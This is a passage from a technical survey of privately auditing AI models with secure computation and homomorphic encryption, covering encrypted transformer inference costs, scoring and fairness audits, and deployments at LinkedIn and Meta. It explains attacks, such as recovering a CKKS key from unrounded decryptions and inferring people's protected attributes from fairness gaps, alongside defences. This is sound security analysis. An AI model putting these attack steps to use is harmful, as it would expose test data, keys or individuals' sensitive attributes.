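Ordinary systems that drop tokens do so after softmax, because most of their work comes later in the layer. Under secure computation, softmax is also slow, so SecDTD drops the tokens before it. Adding SecDTD to BumbleBee cut the time for one item from a film-review test from 209 seconds to 65 on a local network. The paper reports accuracy on eight language tasks for the version built on BOLT. Accuracy rose or stayed about the same on some tasks and fell by up to 0.9 percentage points on others.

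SecDTD always drops the same number of tokens for a given task. Some earlier methods dropped every token below a fixed score, so the number that remained depended on the input. Cai and colleagues warn that this number can serve as a fingerprint of the input. In an audit, it could help the model's owner recognise a test item it had seen before.

Dropping tokens also leaves the model with less of the input. That may matter little for judging whether a film review is positive, but an auditor often writes questions in which one inconspicuous word changes the answer. Average accuracy on standard tasks is weak evidence of how SecDTD would handle such questions.

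None of these later systems has closed the gap in model size. BLB and EncFormer report results for GPT-2, BERT-base and BERT-large (about 340 million parameters), and SecDTD reports only BERT-base. Iron and BOLT were also designed for BERT. Of the two-party systems here, only BumbleBee has run a model with billions of parameters from prompt to output. PUMA and SIGMA have also reached that size, but PUMA runs LLaMA-7B with three parties, and SIGMA, which uses function secret sharing, relies on a trusted dealer.

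### One pass or hundreds

A language model can answer a multiple-choice question in a single pass, which scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The auditor needs only the scores for A, B, C and D, so the parties can skip the rest of the final matrix. They then find which of the four letters has the highest score, compare that letter with the hidden label, and add the result to a shared running total.

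Writing an answer requires a new pass for every token, because each token depends on the ones before it. The parties can keep shares of the keys and values from earlier passes, so each new pass handles only one token. This saves much of the work on activations, but the owner must still multiply by all its weights again, and the parties must repeat nearly all the rounds. Reading a question takes only one pass, because all its tokens go through each layer together and share the same rounds.

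With BOLT's 10,509 rounds and a 50-millisecond round trip, the network delay is about nine minutes for one pass and about 29 hours for a 200-token answer. The auditor can run other test items during the delay, but no single answer arrives sooner. The delay is far longer for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If the auditor scores such a model in one pass to save time, the test measures how well the model does without that reasoning.

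Generation also requires the parties to choose each token. If they do this under secure computation, they must find the largest score in the whole vocabulary, which has 128,256 entries in Llama-3-8B, as Zhang and colleagues note. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a simpler method for encrypted models, in which the client receives the encrypted scores, decrypts them, picks a token and returns its encrypted embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. In an audit, this would give the auditor a raw score for every token in the vocabulary at every step, which would make the model easier to copy. The auditor would also need the owner's embedding table to return the embedding, and that table is part of the weights the protocol is supposed to hide.

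## NEXUS and language models run entirely under encryption

In BOLT, the two parties exchange messages more than ten thousand times to process one test item. CryptoNets needed a single exchange, but its network had only two activation layers. Several groups have since extended this one-round method to full language models, so the auditor can upload the encrypted test and disconnect until the results are ready. This method requires far more computation from the owner, who must compute every softmax and GELU on encrypted numbers.

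### A budget of multiplications

Nearly all of these systems use CKKS, the approximate encryption scheme that BLB also uses. *Lattices, Homomorphic Encryption, and CKKS* (2022) explains that CKKS decryption returns the message plus a small error, which the scheme treats like rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic.

Suppose the arithmetic keeps the last 12 digits and numbers have three decimal places. With small errors, 1.5 might appear as 1,501 and 2 as 2,001. Their product is 3,003,501, which the owner divides by 1,000 to get 3,004, representing 3.004. After the division, the arithmetic keeps only the last nine digits. A second multiplication, followed by the same division, leaves six digits, too few for the seven-digit product of a third multiplication. Each multiplication uses up one level of the ciphertext's budget.

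Bootstrapping restores the budget. The owner takes the exhausted ciphertext and continues as if it still had 12 digits. The hidden number is then off by an unknown multiple of a million, and might be 17,003,004 instead of 3,004. Taking the remainder would fix this, but the remainder isn't a polynomial. A sine wave that repeats every million gives nearly the same result, because it is almost a straight line near zero:

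(1,000,000/2π) · sin(2π · 17,003,004/1,000,000) ≈ 3,003.8.

The owner approximates the sine with a polynomial, which uses levels. In NEXUS, a full ciphertext has 35 levels and bootstrapping takes 14, which leaves 21 for the model.

One bootstrap takes about a thousand times as long as a multiplication, according to *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*. It also requires evaluation keys, which the auditor derives from its secret key and sends to the owner once. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of these keys at 10 to 50 gigabytes, which is at most 10 megabytes per item for a test of 5,000 items.

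### From compressed input to chosen token

NEXUS (Zhang et al., 2025) was the first one-round protocol for standard transformers. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) had already run a six-layer transformer on 128 tokens in 305 seconds, but only after replacing the model's functions with polynomials. NEXUS approximates the original functions and needs no retraining.

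A 128-token input to BERT-base consists of 98,304 numbers. NEXUS multiplies each number by a whole row of weights, so the owner needs a separate ciphertext for each one, with the number repeated in every slot. Sending all these ciphertexts would take terabytes. Instead, the auditor packs the numbers into two ciphertexts as polynomial coefficients, with up to 65,536 in each.

The owner unpacks them by reversing BumbleBee's packing method. To extract the 7 from 7 + 5X + 4X² + 9X³, the owner replaces X with −X and adds the result to the original, which gives 14 + 8X². It then makes a second substitution that changes the sign of X² and adds again, which gives 28. Dividing by 4 leaves 7. A constant polynomial has the same value at every point, so every slot now holds a 7. To extract the 5, the owner first divides the original polynomial by X.

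NEXUS approximates GELU with zero below −4, a cubic polynomial from there to −1.95, a sixth-degree polynomial up to 3, and x itself above that. BumbleBee selected among such pieces with secure comparisons between the parties. NEXUS has to replace the comparison with a polynomial that pushes numbers between −1 and 1 towards the nearer end. A simple example is (3x − x³)/2. Applying it six times starting from 0.2 gives 0.296, 0.431, 0.607, 0.798, 0.943 and 0.995, and starting from −0.2 gives the same numbers with minus signs. NEXUS applies four polynomials of degree 9 in a row.

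These approximations fail outside their intended range. The same polynomial turns 3 into −9, and applying it again gives 351. Developers therefore measure the range on sample text. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two large text collections and found no general shift in range, though some layers deviated. They added safety margins but warned that this calibration can't guarantee that every input stays within range. Unusual test questions are more likely to fall outside it, and an auditor could mistake the resulting nonsense for a failure of the model itself.

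The last step is argmax, which finds the token with the highest score among 30,522 in BERT's vocabulary or 128,256 in Llama-3-8B's. NEXUS needs about 15 comparison steps for BERT and 17 for Llama, whereas the best earlier method needed one per vocabulary entry. If the scores are (3, 1, 2, 4), the owner rotates them by one place to get (1, 2, 4, 3) and keeps the larger number in each slot, which gives (3, 2, 4, 4). Rotating this by two places and comparing again gives (4, 4, 4, 4). The owner then compares the original scores with this maximum to mark the position of the highest score. On a CPU, argmax over BERT's vocabulary took 54 seconds, compared with 3,004 for the earlier method.

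Argmax also keeps the raw scores from the auditor. For a multiple-choice question with four letters, it takes only two steps.

### Whole runs and added-up parts

NEXUS uses 164 megabytes of traffic for one BERT-base item. Zhang and colleagues report that this is 372.5 times less than BOLT and 53.6 times less than BumbleBee. A test of 5,000 items would need 0.8 terabytes with NEXUS. BumbleBee would need about 44 terabytes at that ratio, or 32 at the 6.4 gigabytes per item that Lu and colleagues reported.

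The reported time per item for NEXUS is 857 seconds on a 32-core CPU, 62% of it spent on bootstrapping, and 37.3 seconds on four A100 GPUs. The CPU version is 1.8 times as fast as BumbleBee over a slow connection, but BumbleBee is faster on a fast local network, where it takes only a few minutes per item.

These times are averages over a batch of 32 inputs, so the first answer would arrive after about 20 minutes on the GPUs. They are also sums of separately timed operations, so the 37 seconds is an estimate for a system that nobody had run from start to finish. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, object that the parts of NEXUS arrange numbers in ciphertexts in incompatible ways, and that the total leaves out the time needed to convert between them.

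THOR (2025) took 602 seconds to run BERT-base on one item with a single A100. The MOAI paper describes this as an end-to-end result, but Jayashankar and colleagues list THOR among the systems whose totals are sums of component times.

MOAI reduces the time to 2.36 minutes per item on one GPU. Like CryptoNets, it puts corresponding numbers from many inputs into one ciphertext. The numbers that softmax and layer normalisation add up are then in the same slots of different ciphertexts, so the owner can add them without rotations. This suits an audit, but only with large batches. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives MOAI's batch size as 256 and calculates that a batch of 16 would leave 93% of the slots unused. A full batch takes about ten hours, so the 20 batches needed for 5,000 items take a little over eight days.

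Memory becomes a problem for larger models because the owner has to convert the unencrypted weights into large polynomials before multiplying them with ciphertexts. For Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the converted weights take up 112 terabytes. Cerium uses repeated patterns in these polynomials to store them in 982 gigabytes without losing information, and loads each layer into GPU memory shortly before using it. On eight B200 GPUs, it took 43 seconds to process a 128-token prompt and produce the first token, compared with 0.02 seconds for the unencrypted model on one GPU.

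Themis, a system by Fan and colleagues, runs all 32 layers of the same model on one H100 GPU in 366 seconds. Cerium takes 370 seconds on one H100. Both results are more credible because the two systems were built independently and their times are so close.

Long inputs remain difficult. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems*, found that a standard way of splitting ciphertexts made two GPUs 2.25 times slower than one, because of the time spent exchanging data. Encryption increases the data needed to pass 1,024 tokens between GPUs from 2 megabytes to 1.3 gigabytes. Their system, AEGIS, places numbers on the same GPU if the model will combine them. With four GPUs, it ran up to 3.86 times as fast as with one and handled inputs of 2,048 tokens on BERT-base. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026),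 in *FESC*, report 77.3 minutes on one GPU for a different kind of model with the same input length, and describe this as faster than AEGIS on four. They also list inputs of up to 128 tokens for EncryptedLLM, another one-round system.

The table covers these systems and two that generate text, Cachemir and AR-HE. "Per item" marks averages over a batch.

| System and model | Tokens | Hardware | Time | Basis |
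|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS, BERT-base | 128 | 4 A100 | 37 s per item | sum of parts |
| NEXUS, Llama-3-8B | 8 | 4 A100 | 52 s per item | sum of parts |
| THOR, BERT-base | 128 | 1 A100 | 602 s | disputed |
| MOAI, BERT-base | 128 | 1 GPU | 142 s per item | measured |
| Cerium, BERT-base | 128 | 8 B200 | 8.8 s | measured |
| Cerium, Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 B200 | 43 s | measured |
| Themis, Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 366 s | measured |
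| AEGIS, BERT-base | 2,048 | 4 GPUs | over 77 min | FESC's comparison |
| Cachemir, Llama-3-8B | 1 new token | GPU | under 100 s | authors' result |
| AR-HE, GPT-2 small | 1 new token | 1 H100 | 544 s | measured |
| AR-HE, Llama-3-8B | 1 new token | 1 H100 | at least 26 min | estimate |

At Cerium's speed, 5,000 multiple-choice questions would take 60 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. BumbleBee would need nearly four weeks to run the same number of eight-token prompts through a slightly smaller model, although it ran on CPUs. Auditing an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore feasible if the questions are short. Jayashankar and colleagues checked Llama's encrypted answers on multiple-choice questions because the standard benchmarks need more than 128 tokens. On BERT-base, Cerium's accuracy on the RTE test was 69.3%, the same as without encryption.

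Most of this work aims to protect a customer's prompt, but an audit also has to protect the weights. Fan and colleagues state that Themis doesn't protect them. In their system, the client looks up each token's embedding, so it needs the embedding table. For Llama-3-8B, that table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 525 million of the model's 8 billion parameters. To keep the table secret, an owner would have to do the lookup under encryption, as in BumbleBee, and also hide the errors in the returned ciphertexts, as in Gazelle.

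### Generating text under encryption

Llama-3-8B works on a single list of 4,096 numbers for each new token of an answer, while a ciphertext has 32,768 slots. MOAI would fill the empty slots with other inputs, which is awkward when prompts and answers differ in length. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the empty slots with copies of the same list, so that one multiplication replaces several.

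Cachemir also keeps the attention cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, encrypted. The owner adds each new token's keys and values to the existing ciphertexts. On a CPU, Cachemir generates text 49 times as fast as MOAI and 67 times as fast as THOR. On a GPU, it takes less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B.

Yu, Ding and colleagues found in *ROSETTA* (2026) that nonlinear functions take more than 70% of that time. Softmax over 1,024 scores needs 1,024 exponentials but only one reciprocal. CKKS handles the exponentials well because it processes thousands of numbers at once, but it needs many multiplications to compute a reciprocal over a wide range. ROSETTA moves the reciprocal to TFHE, a scheme that encrypts single numbers and can apply a lookup table while refreshing the ciphertext. This cut the time for one softmax from 44 seconds to 22 and made text generation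 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as with Cachemir.

Cachemir doesn't choose the next token under encryption, so the auditor would have to stay online to choose each one. AR-HE, the system in *Static Bootstrap Placement*, chooses the token and looks up its embedding under encryption. Leaving the choice to the auditor would save AR-HE's server only 2.2% of its time per token.

AR-HE also plans every bootstrap in advance. Each stage of the model needs a certain number of levels, and the owner bootstraps a ciphertext only if it has fewer. The owner can plan this because the number of levels left depends on the architecture and the length of the text, not on the hidden words. Planning also lets the owner skip bootstraps that don't affect the output and combine others. With these savings and an encrypted cache, generating one new GPT-2 token takes 1,072 bootstraps instead of 11,751. Each new token still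 takes 544 seconds, after 77 minutes to process a prompt of about 32 tokens. These runs used random weights, which shouldn't change the speed, but they can't be used to judge the quality of the answers. In tests on an even smaller model, AR-HE sometimes picked the second-best token when the top two scores were close.

Even at Cachemir's speed, a 200-token answer could take five and a half hours, and 5,000 such answers would occupy one machine for about three years. For now, one-round audits are practical for questions the model can answer with a single token.

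### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

The owner usually sees the score at the end of an audit. With CKKS, the auditor has to be careful about what it discloses, because the error in a decrypted result can reveal the secret key.

The toy encryption scheme used to introduce homomorphic encryption shows why. The auditor's key was 37, all numbers kept only their last three digits, and the owner returned the pair (109, 934). The auditor computed 934 − 109·37, got 901, and rounded it to 900. CKKS leaves out the rounding. If the auditor then reports 901, the owner can subtract it from 934 and learn that 109 times the key ends in 033. The only three-digit key that fits is 037. If the auditor reports 900 instead, the same calculation gives the wrong key, 826.

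Li and Micciancio demonstrated this attack on CKKS in 2021, as *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) recounts. An owner who recovers the key can decrypt every test item it has received. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) describes an attacker who knows the inputs and can compare the exact result with the approximate one. But according to *HE-OFT* (2026), the attack works even if the attacker can't predict the result, so keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent it.

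The attack needs decrypted values with their errors, so an auditor can prevent it by keeping those values private. The auditor can turn each decrypted output into a letter, compare it with the label and publish only the number of correct answers. The owner can also add up the correct answers under encryption. If the decrypted total is 3,561.0004, the auditor should publish 3,561. Rounding removes the error because the true total is a whole number and the error is far too small to change the rounded result. A gap between two groups needs decimals, so the auditor has to round it to a step much larger than the error, and a value close to a rounding boundary could still reveal a little about the error.

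Revealing raw scores, probabilities or unrounded averages is dangerous. An auditor who showed them in a dispute over one item could expose the rest of the test. It would be safer to rerun the disputed item under a new key used only for that item.

If the auditor has to release unrounded values, it can first add random noise much larger than the error. OpenFHE, a widely used encryption library, supports this. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* cites later attacks that succeed when someone sets the noise for one computation and then runs another. *HE-OFT* adds that an attacker can average the noise away by repeating queries. With fresh noise of typical size 500, the average of 10,000 decryptions of the same ciphertext is off by about 5. The auditor therefore has to fix the computation and the number of disclosures in advance.

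Rounding protects the key only if the owner follows the protocol. In the toy scheme, a dishonest owner could return (10, 0) instead of the real result. The auditor would compute 0 − 10·37, which counts as 630, and round it to 6. If the auditor reports 6, the owner learns that the last two digits of the key lie between 35 and 45. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) shows that such attacks also work on an exact scheme, and that each disclosed bit of a decrypted result can reveal one bit of the key. It advises against using homomorphic encryption wherever the party doing the computation might learn anything about the decrypted result. In an audit, a published score would give the owner such information.

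## A chest X-ray test and a fairness audit run under secure computation

A diagnostic model that works well at one hospital may do worse at another, so a hospital has good reason to test it on its own patients before buying. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test, run with CrypTFlow2 on one machine for the hospital's scans and another for the vendor's weights. The hospital's side received the model's answer for every X-ray. The two parties could instead keep the answers hidden and release only a score, which would protect the model better but give the hospital less to examine.

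### Twelve days of X-rays

The model was a DenseNet-121, an image classifier with 121 layers and 7 million parameters. It takes a 320-by-320-pixel chest X-ray and gives a probability for each of 14 findings. Soin and colleagues chose it as the best of five leading entries in CheXpert, a public competition. They tested it on 668 images from the competition's private test set and 481 images from three hospitals and three outpatient centres. The 1,149 images came from seven sites in the US and India, and panels of radiologists supplied the correct answers.

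They scored the model by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. These are the scores on the competition's images:

| Finding | Without encryption | With encryption |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.89 | 0.89 |
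| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On the other 481 images, all four findings they scored had the same AUROC with and without encryption, to two decimals.

For an enlarged heart, the encrypted score and confidence interval (0.87 to 0.93) are identical to those for "no finding", but the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, is 0.168 both with and without encryption. The repeated score and interval may be a copying error in the table, although enlarged heart also showed the largest difference between the encrypted and unencrypted outputs. That difference was not statistically significant, but the test compares only the overall spread of the outputs, so it would have missed a protocol that swapped two patients' answers. Comparing the outputs image by image would have been stricter.

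The small number of patients adds more uncertainty to the results than the encryption does. Even without encryption, the confidence interval for consolidation runs from 0.73 to 0.88.

Each encrypted image took 15 minutes to process and required 60 gigabytes of traffic between two four-core machines. Without encryption, an image takes 0.3 seconds to process, and its file is 0.3 megabytes. The whole test would therefore take about 12 days (287 hours) on one pair of machines and 69 terabytes of traffic, compared with less than six minutes without encryption.

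According to Microsoft's *EzPC*, an article about the same project, processing the set of about 500 images took five days and cost less than $100. Running all the images in parallel would have taken 15 minutes, but 962 machines would have had to exchange 29 terabytes in that time, or about 257 gigabits per second. This is plausible inside a large data centre, but a hospital with a 1-gigabit connection would need almost three days just to transfer the data. If the two parties used different cloud companies, the transfer alone would cost over $1,400 at 5 cents per gigabyte. Newer protocols need less traffic, and if Cheetah's saving on ResNet-50 carried over to this model, each X-ray would need under 5 gigabytes of traffic.

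Soin and colleagues argue that secure computation, though slower, can save time overall because legal agreements to share scans or weights take weeks or months. They did not compare the two. A hospital would probably still want a contract, since CrypTFlow2 protects the scans and weights only if both parties follow the protocol.

The researchers also ran the model without encryption on the same images, so this was a trial of the technology rather than an audit between parties keeping secrets from each other. In a real audit with the same protocol, the hospital would get 14 probabilities per image, about 16,000 in all, which would help it train an imitation of the model. It could also look up every patient the model got wrong. The vendor would get no output, not even the score, and would have to trust the hospital to report the score accurately.

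### From hidden answers to a score

To release only a score, the parties leave each prediction as shares and continue the computation. For a model that picks one of several classes, they find the highest-scoring class with the comparisons that CrypTFlow2 uses for max pooling. They then test whether this class equals the auditor's secret label. The result is a hidden bit zᵢ, which is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, and

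accuracy = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)/n.

Once the parties have converted the bits to additive shares, they can compute the sum without exchanging messages. This example has five items and again uses only the last two digits of each number.

| Item | Correct? | Owner's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58 | 43 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 88 |
| 3 | 1 | 91 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 61 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 93 |
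| Sum | 3 | 8 | 95 |

Each party adds up its own column, and they reveal the two sums, 8 and 95. These add up to 103, which is 3 modulo 100. The accuracy is 3/5, and neither party learns which three answers were correct.

Comparing the model's probabilities with a threshold under secure computation adds very little communication to an audit. With CrypTFlow2's protocol, five comparisons per X-ray would take less than 3 megabytes for all 1,149 images, whereas running the model took 69 terabytes.

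Fairness measures need similar counts, split by group. Suppose an auditor tests a bank's model on 1,000 loan applicants from groups A and B and knows which of them are creditworthy.

| Count | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Creditworthy | 300 | 100 |
| Creditworthy and accepted | 240 | 80 |
| Not creditworthy | 300 | 300 |
| Not creditworthy but accepted | 60 | 60 |

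The demographic parity gap compares how often the model accepts people in each group, whether or not they are creditworthy:

|300/600 − 140/400| = |50% − 35%| = 15 percentage points.

Equalised odds compares the groups separately among creditworthy applicants and among the others:

|240/300 − 80/100| = 0 and |60/300 − 60/300| = 0.

The model's accuracy is 80% in both groups. It satisfies equalised odds perfectly but has a large demographic parity gap because a larger share of group A is creditworthy. The two sides therefore have to agree on which fairness measure to use before the audit. If they reveal only one gap, nobody can calculate the other afterwards.

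To count the accepted applicants in group A, the parties multiply each hidden answer by a bit that is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The auditor knows this bit, so one oblivious transfer per applicant is enough. The auditor also knows the first, second and fourth rows of the table, so revealing the four acceptance counts to it would let it calculate every rate. If the auditor should learn only a gap, the parties have to do the divisions under secure computation. The entire audit needs only a few divisions, compared with millions of activations for a single item.

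In one demonstration of such an audit, a model owner and an investigator split their inputs into secret shares and distributed them among three servers, which ran the model and calculated its rates of positive predictions on the shares. The investigator saw that the model gave a positive prediction to 24% of men and 19% of women. Among people who should have received a positive prediction, the rates were 39.9% for men and 40% for women. As in the loan example, the model looks nearly equal on the second measure but not on the first.

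Soin and colleagues object to involving more parties because the others have to trust them and because extra parties can add legal and compliance work, slowing the tests that secure computation was meant to speed up.

### Ranking scores and grading text

AUROC takes more work than accuracy, because it depends on the order of the model's scores. Suppose three patients with a disease get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without it get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The 0.9 beats all three healthy patients, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 beat two each, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. In general,

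AUROC = (pairs in which the positive item scores higher + half the tied pairs)/(positive items × negative items).

Comparing each of 2,500 positive items with each of 2,500 negative items takes 6.25 million comparisons, or about 3 gigabytes of traffic at CrypTFlow2's rate. Measuring accuracy on a yes-or-no question takes only 5,000 comparisons. But 3 gigabytes is only a twentieth of the traffic one X-ray took, so the extra traffic matters mainly for small models or very large tests.

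Sorting the scores takes fewer comparisons. An ordinary sorting program uses earlier results to choose what to compare next, which would reveal the order. The parties instead use a sorting network, a fixed list of comparisons that works for any input. A standard network for up to 8,192 items has 327,679 comparisons, each followed by a hidden swap. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) cites a protocol that sorts a million hidden 32-bit numbers in 1,227 seconds.

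*ppAURORA* (2021) shows how two servers can compute the AUROC from a sorted list, using multiplications on shares and a division at the end. It needs a separate algorithm for ties. If a useless model gives every patient a score of 0.5, a method that ignores ties could report an AUROC of 1 because the sick patients happen to come first in the list. Fixed-point rounding makes ties more common.

The parties could also compare a random sample of pairs. For an AUROC of 0.9, 10,000 pairs give a standard error of 0.003, much smaller than the uncertainty in the X-ray test. The parties would have to draw the pairs jointly so that neither side can choose favourable ones.

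Free-text answers are much harder to score. The simplest method compares the answer's tokens with those of a reference answer, but it marks "Paris, France" wrong if the reference is "Paris". An auditor can reduce such errors by asking for a number or a single word in a fixed format. Grading a hidden explanation or essay requires running a second language model inside the protocol.

A public grader saves some work because both parties know its weights W. Each can multiply its own share of the hidden text by W without sending anything, and the results are shares of the correct product. In BumbleBee's run of LLaMA-7B, products with secret weights took about two-thirds of the time. A public grader of that size would avoid most of this work, but the activations and the attention products would remain. It would also have to process the question, the reference and the answer, often hundreds of tokens.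 If the grader splits text into different tokens from the tested model, the parties must convert the hidden answer into the grader's tokens.

The model owner could also train its model to score well with a public grader. The auditor can prevent this by keeping the grader's weights secret, but this adds all the computation of a second secret model. Graders also make mistakes, which nobody will notice if nobody reads the answers. A reasonable compromise is to reveal a small random sample, perhaps 50 answers out of 5,000, and have people check the grades.

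### A group with one member

An average over one person reveals that person's result. If a test includes only one applicant over 80, the acceptance rate for this group is either 0% or 100%, so the auditor learns the model's decision about that applicant.

The protocol can withhold the rate for any group with fewer than, say, 50 members. But the auditor might still learn the model's decision on a single applicant by subtraction. If the model accepts 140 of the 400 applicants in group B, and 139 of the 399 who remain when the auditor leaves one out, it accepted that applicant. The auditor could also reach the minimum by entering one applicant 50 times. The owner can't see the duplicates, so it should limit the number of rates released as well as set a minimum group size.

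Fairness scores can also leak information to the model's owner. In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) consider a company whose developers know the people in a test but not their race or sex. A separate compliance team knows these attributes but tells the developers only the demographic parity gap. The developers can submit a model that accepts one person and rejects everyone else. With the groups from the loan example, the gap (group A's acceptance rate minus group B's) is 1/600 if the person belongs to A and −1/400 if the person belongs to B. The developers can therefore learn the person's group from the sign and the size of that group from the number.

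A model that accepts only one person would look suspicious, so Hamman and colleagues also describe a less obvious version. The developers submit an ordinary model and a copy whose decision differs for one person, and compare the two gaps. With enough queries, they can work out everyone's group.

A private audit makes this harder because the owner doesn't know who is in the test. But an owner who suspects that a particular customer is in it could still submit a model that accepts only that customer. A gap of zero would show that the customer isn't in the test.

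Hamman and colleagues propose adding enough noise to the gap to give differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data changes the probability of any published result only slightly. The usual method sets the noise for the worst possible test, in which a group may have a single member and moving one person can change the gap completely. Their method adjusts the noise to the actual data, which gives more accurate results. In a test with groups of 600 and 400, moving one person changes the gap by less than half a percentage point, so noise of about that size would barely affect a 15-point gap. In a group of five, one person can change the rate by 20 points, and enough noise to hide that would make the result useless.

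### Measuring bias inside LinkedIn

Companies have used secure computation to measure racial bias in their own products. They usually run the model on their own computers without secure computation, and use cryptography to protect information about their users' race. This avoids the slow part of a two-party audit, which is running the model cryptographically.

LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, who volunteered it in a survey. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) proposed estimating race or ethnicity for the other members and measuring bias without letting any team see a member's identity, estimated race and test results together. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system LinkedIn now uses.

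Both parties are teams at LinkedIn. A testing team estimates the probability that a member belongs to each of six groups from the member's surname and postal area, using US census tables. It adds the survey answers after randomly changing about 5% of them. A product team holds the results of the AI system under test.

To match their records without showing each other the member IDs, the teams use encryption that gives the same result whichever team encrypts first. In a toy version, each team raises an ID to its own secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the ID is 5, the testing team's power is 3 and the product team's power is 7. If the testing team goes first, it gets 10, and the product team turns this into 14. If the product team goes first, it gets 17, and the testing team turns this into 14. Both records carry the number 14, so the testing team can join them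 and then delete the number.

The product team's results arrive under homomorphic encryption. The testing team multiplies each one by the member's group probability and adds them up. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for a group, and the system gave a good result to the first and third. The estimated rate for the group is

(0.8·1 + 0.3·0 + 0.1·1)/(0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.9/1.2 = 75%.

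This encryption scheme can't divide, so the product team decrypts the numerator and denominator and does the division itself. The testing team first multiplies both numbers by the same random factor to hide them, but this hides less than Osoba and colleagues suggest. If the true numbers are 13 and 50 and the factor is 7, the product team sees 91 and 350, and can recover 13 and 50 by dividing both by their greatest common divisor, 7. The factor protects the true numbers only when they share a divisor greater than 1.

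The product team learns the rate for each group and a confidence interval. To get the interval, it has the testing team repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data. In a test on artificial data with known answers, the encrypted results were correct to within 0.0003. Osoba and colleagues found that debugging was harder than designing the cryptography. Testing cost at least ten times as much as it does for comparable single-party software.

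They report results for two ranking systems. In one that ranks members, they combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared neighbouring places in the list, looking for cases in which the lower-placed person turned out to be the better match. They found no significant sign of bias in the top six places. In a system that recommends items to members, they compared the quality of recommendations for all six groups and found no significant differences.

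These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which is a lenient rule. Two independent estimates of 0.50 and 0.53, each with a margin of error of 0.02, have overlapping intervals even though their difference is statistically significant.

The estimated probabilities can also hide a real gap, as Osoba and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B. Surnames and addresses give half the members a 70% probability of belonging to A and the other half a 30% probability. If these probabilities are accurate and the model's decisions don't depend on surname or address within each group, the method estimates acceptance rates of 43.7% and 41.3%, a gap of 2.4 points instead of 15.

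### Outside partners at Meta

Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes a voluntary survey that asks Instagram users in the US about their race or ethnicity. Meta (2021) named the polling company YouGov as the survey's administrator. Northeastern University, Texas Southern University, the University of Central Florida and the company Oasis Labs agreed to act as facilitators, which hold the answers as shares. YouGov stores each answer under a random number and deletes the original within 30 days of passing on the shares.

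| Participant | What it can read | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Each answer and its random number | Which user gave the answer |
| Facilitators | Random numbers and their own shares | The answers and the model's outputs |
| Meta | Which user has which random number, its model's outputs, the final sums | Each user's answer |

To measure bias, Meta encrypts its model's output for every respondent and sends it to the facilitators. They add up the outputs for a chosen group, add noise for differential privacy and return the encrypted sum. Meta decrypts only this sum. All the facilitators would have to combine their shares to recover anyone's answer.

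Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI* lists zero-knowledge range proofs among the system's techniques. These prove that a hidden number lies within an allowed range without revealing the number. Without them, Meta could enter a million for one user and zero for everyone else. The sum for a group would then be about a million if that user belonged to it and about zero if not, and ordinary noise wouldn't hide the difference. If each output is limited to 1, the noise can hide any one person's contribution.

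Meta's announcement gives examples of what it might measure, such as whether posts by people of some races reach more users, but it reports no results. Oasis Labs writes that only the organisation that owns the model learns the measurements. The survey therefore protects users from Meta, but it doesn't let an outsider check Meta's models. Meta chooses which outputs to upload, and a range proof can't show that they came from the model that Instagram uses.

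## TRUCE and the price of a benchmark-sized audit

LinkedIn and Meta run the models they test in the clear. TRUCE, a platform that Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India released in May 2024, can run an entire language model under cryptography. They timed it on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and we can use those timings to estimate how long a full benchmark would take.

TRUCE offers five arrangements, and the two sides choose one according to whom they trust.

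| Arrangement | Where the model runs | What the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|
| API | Owner's machines | The owner, who sees the test |
| Open weights | Auditor's machines | The auditor, who reports the score |
| Third party | A referee's machine | The referee, who sees everything |
| Secure enclave | Isolated hardware | The hardware and its maker |
| Cryptography | One machine on each side | The protocol and its assumptions |

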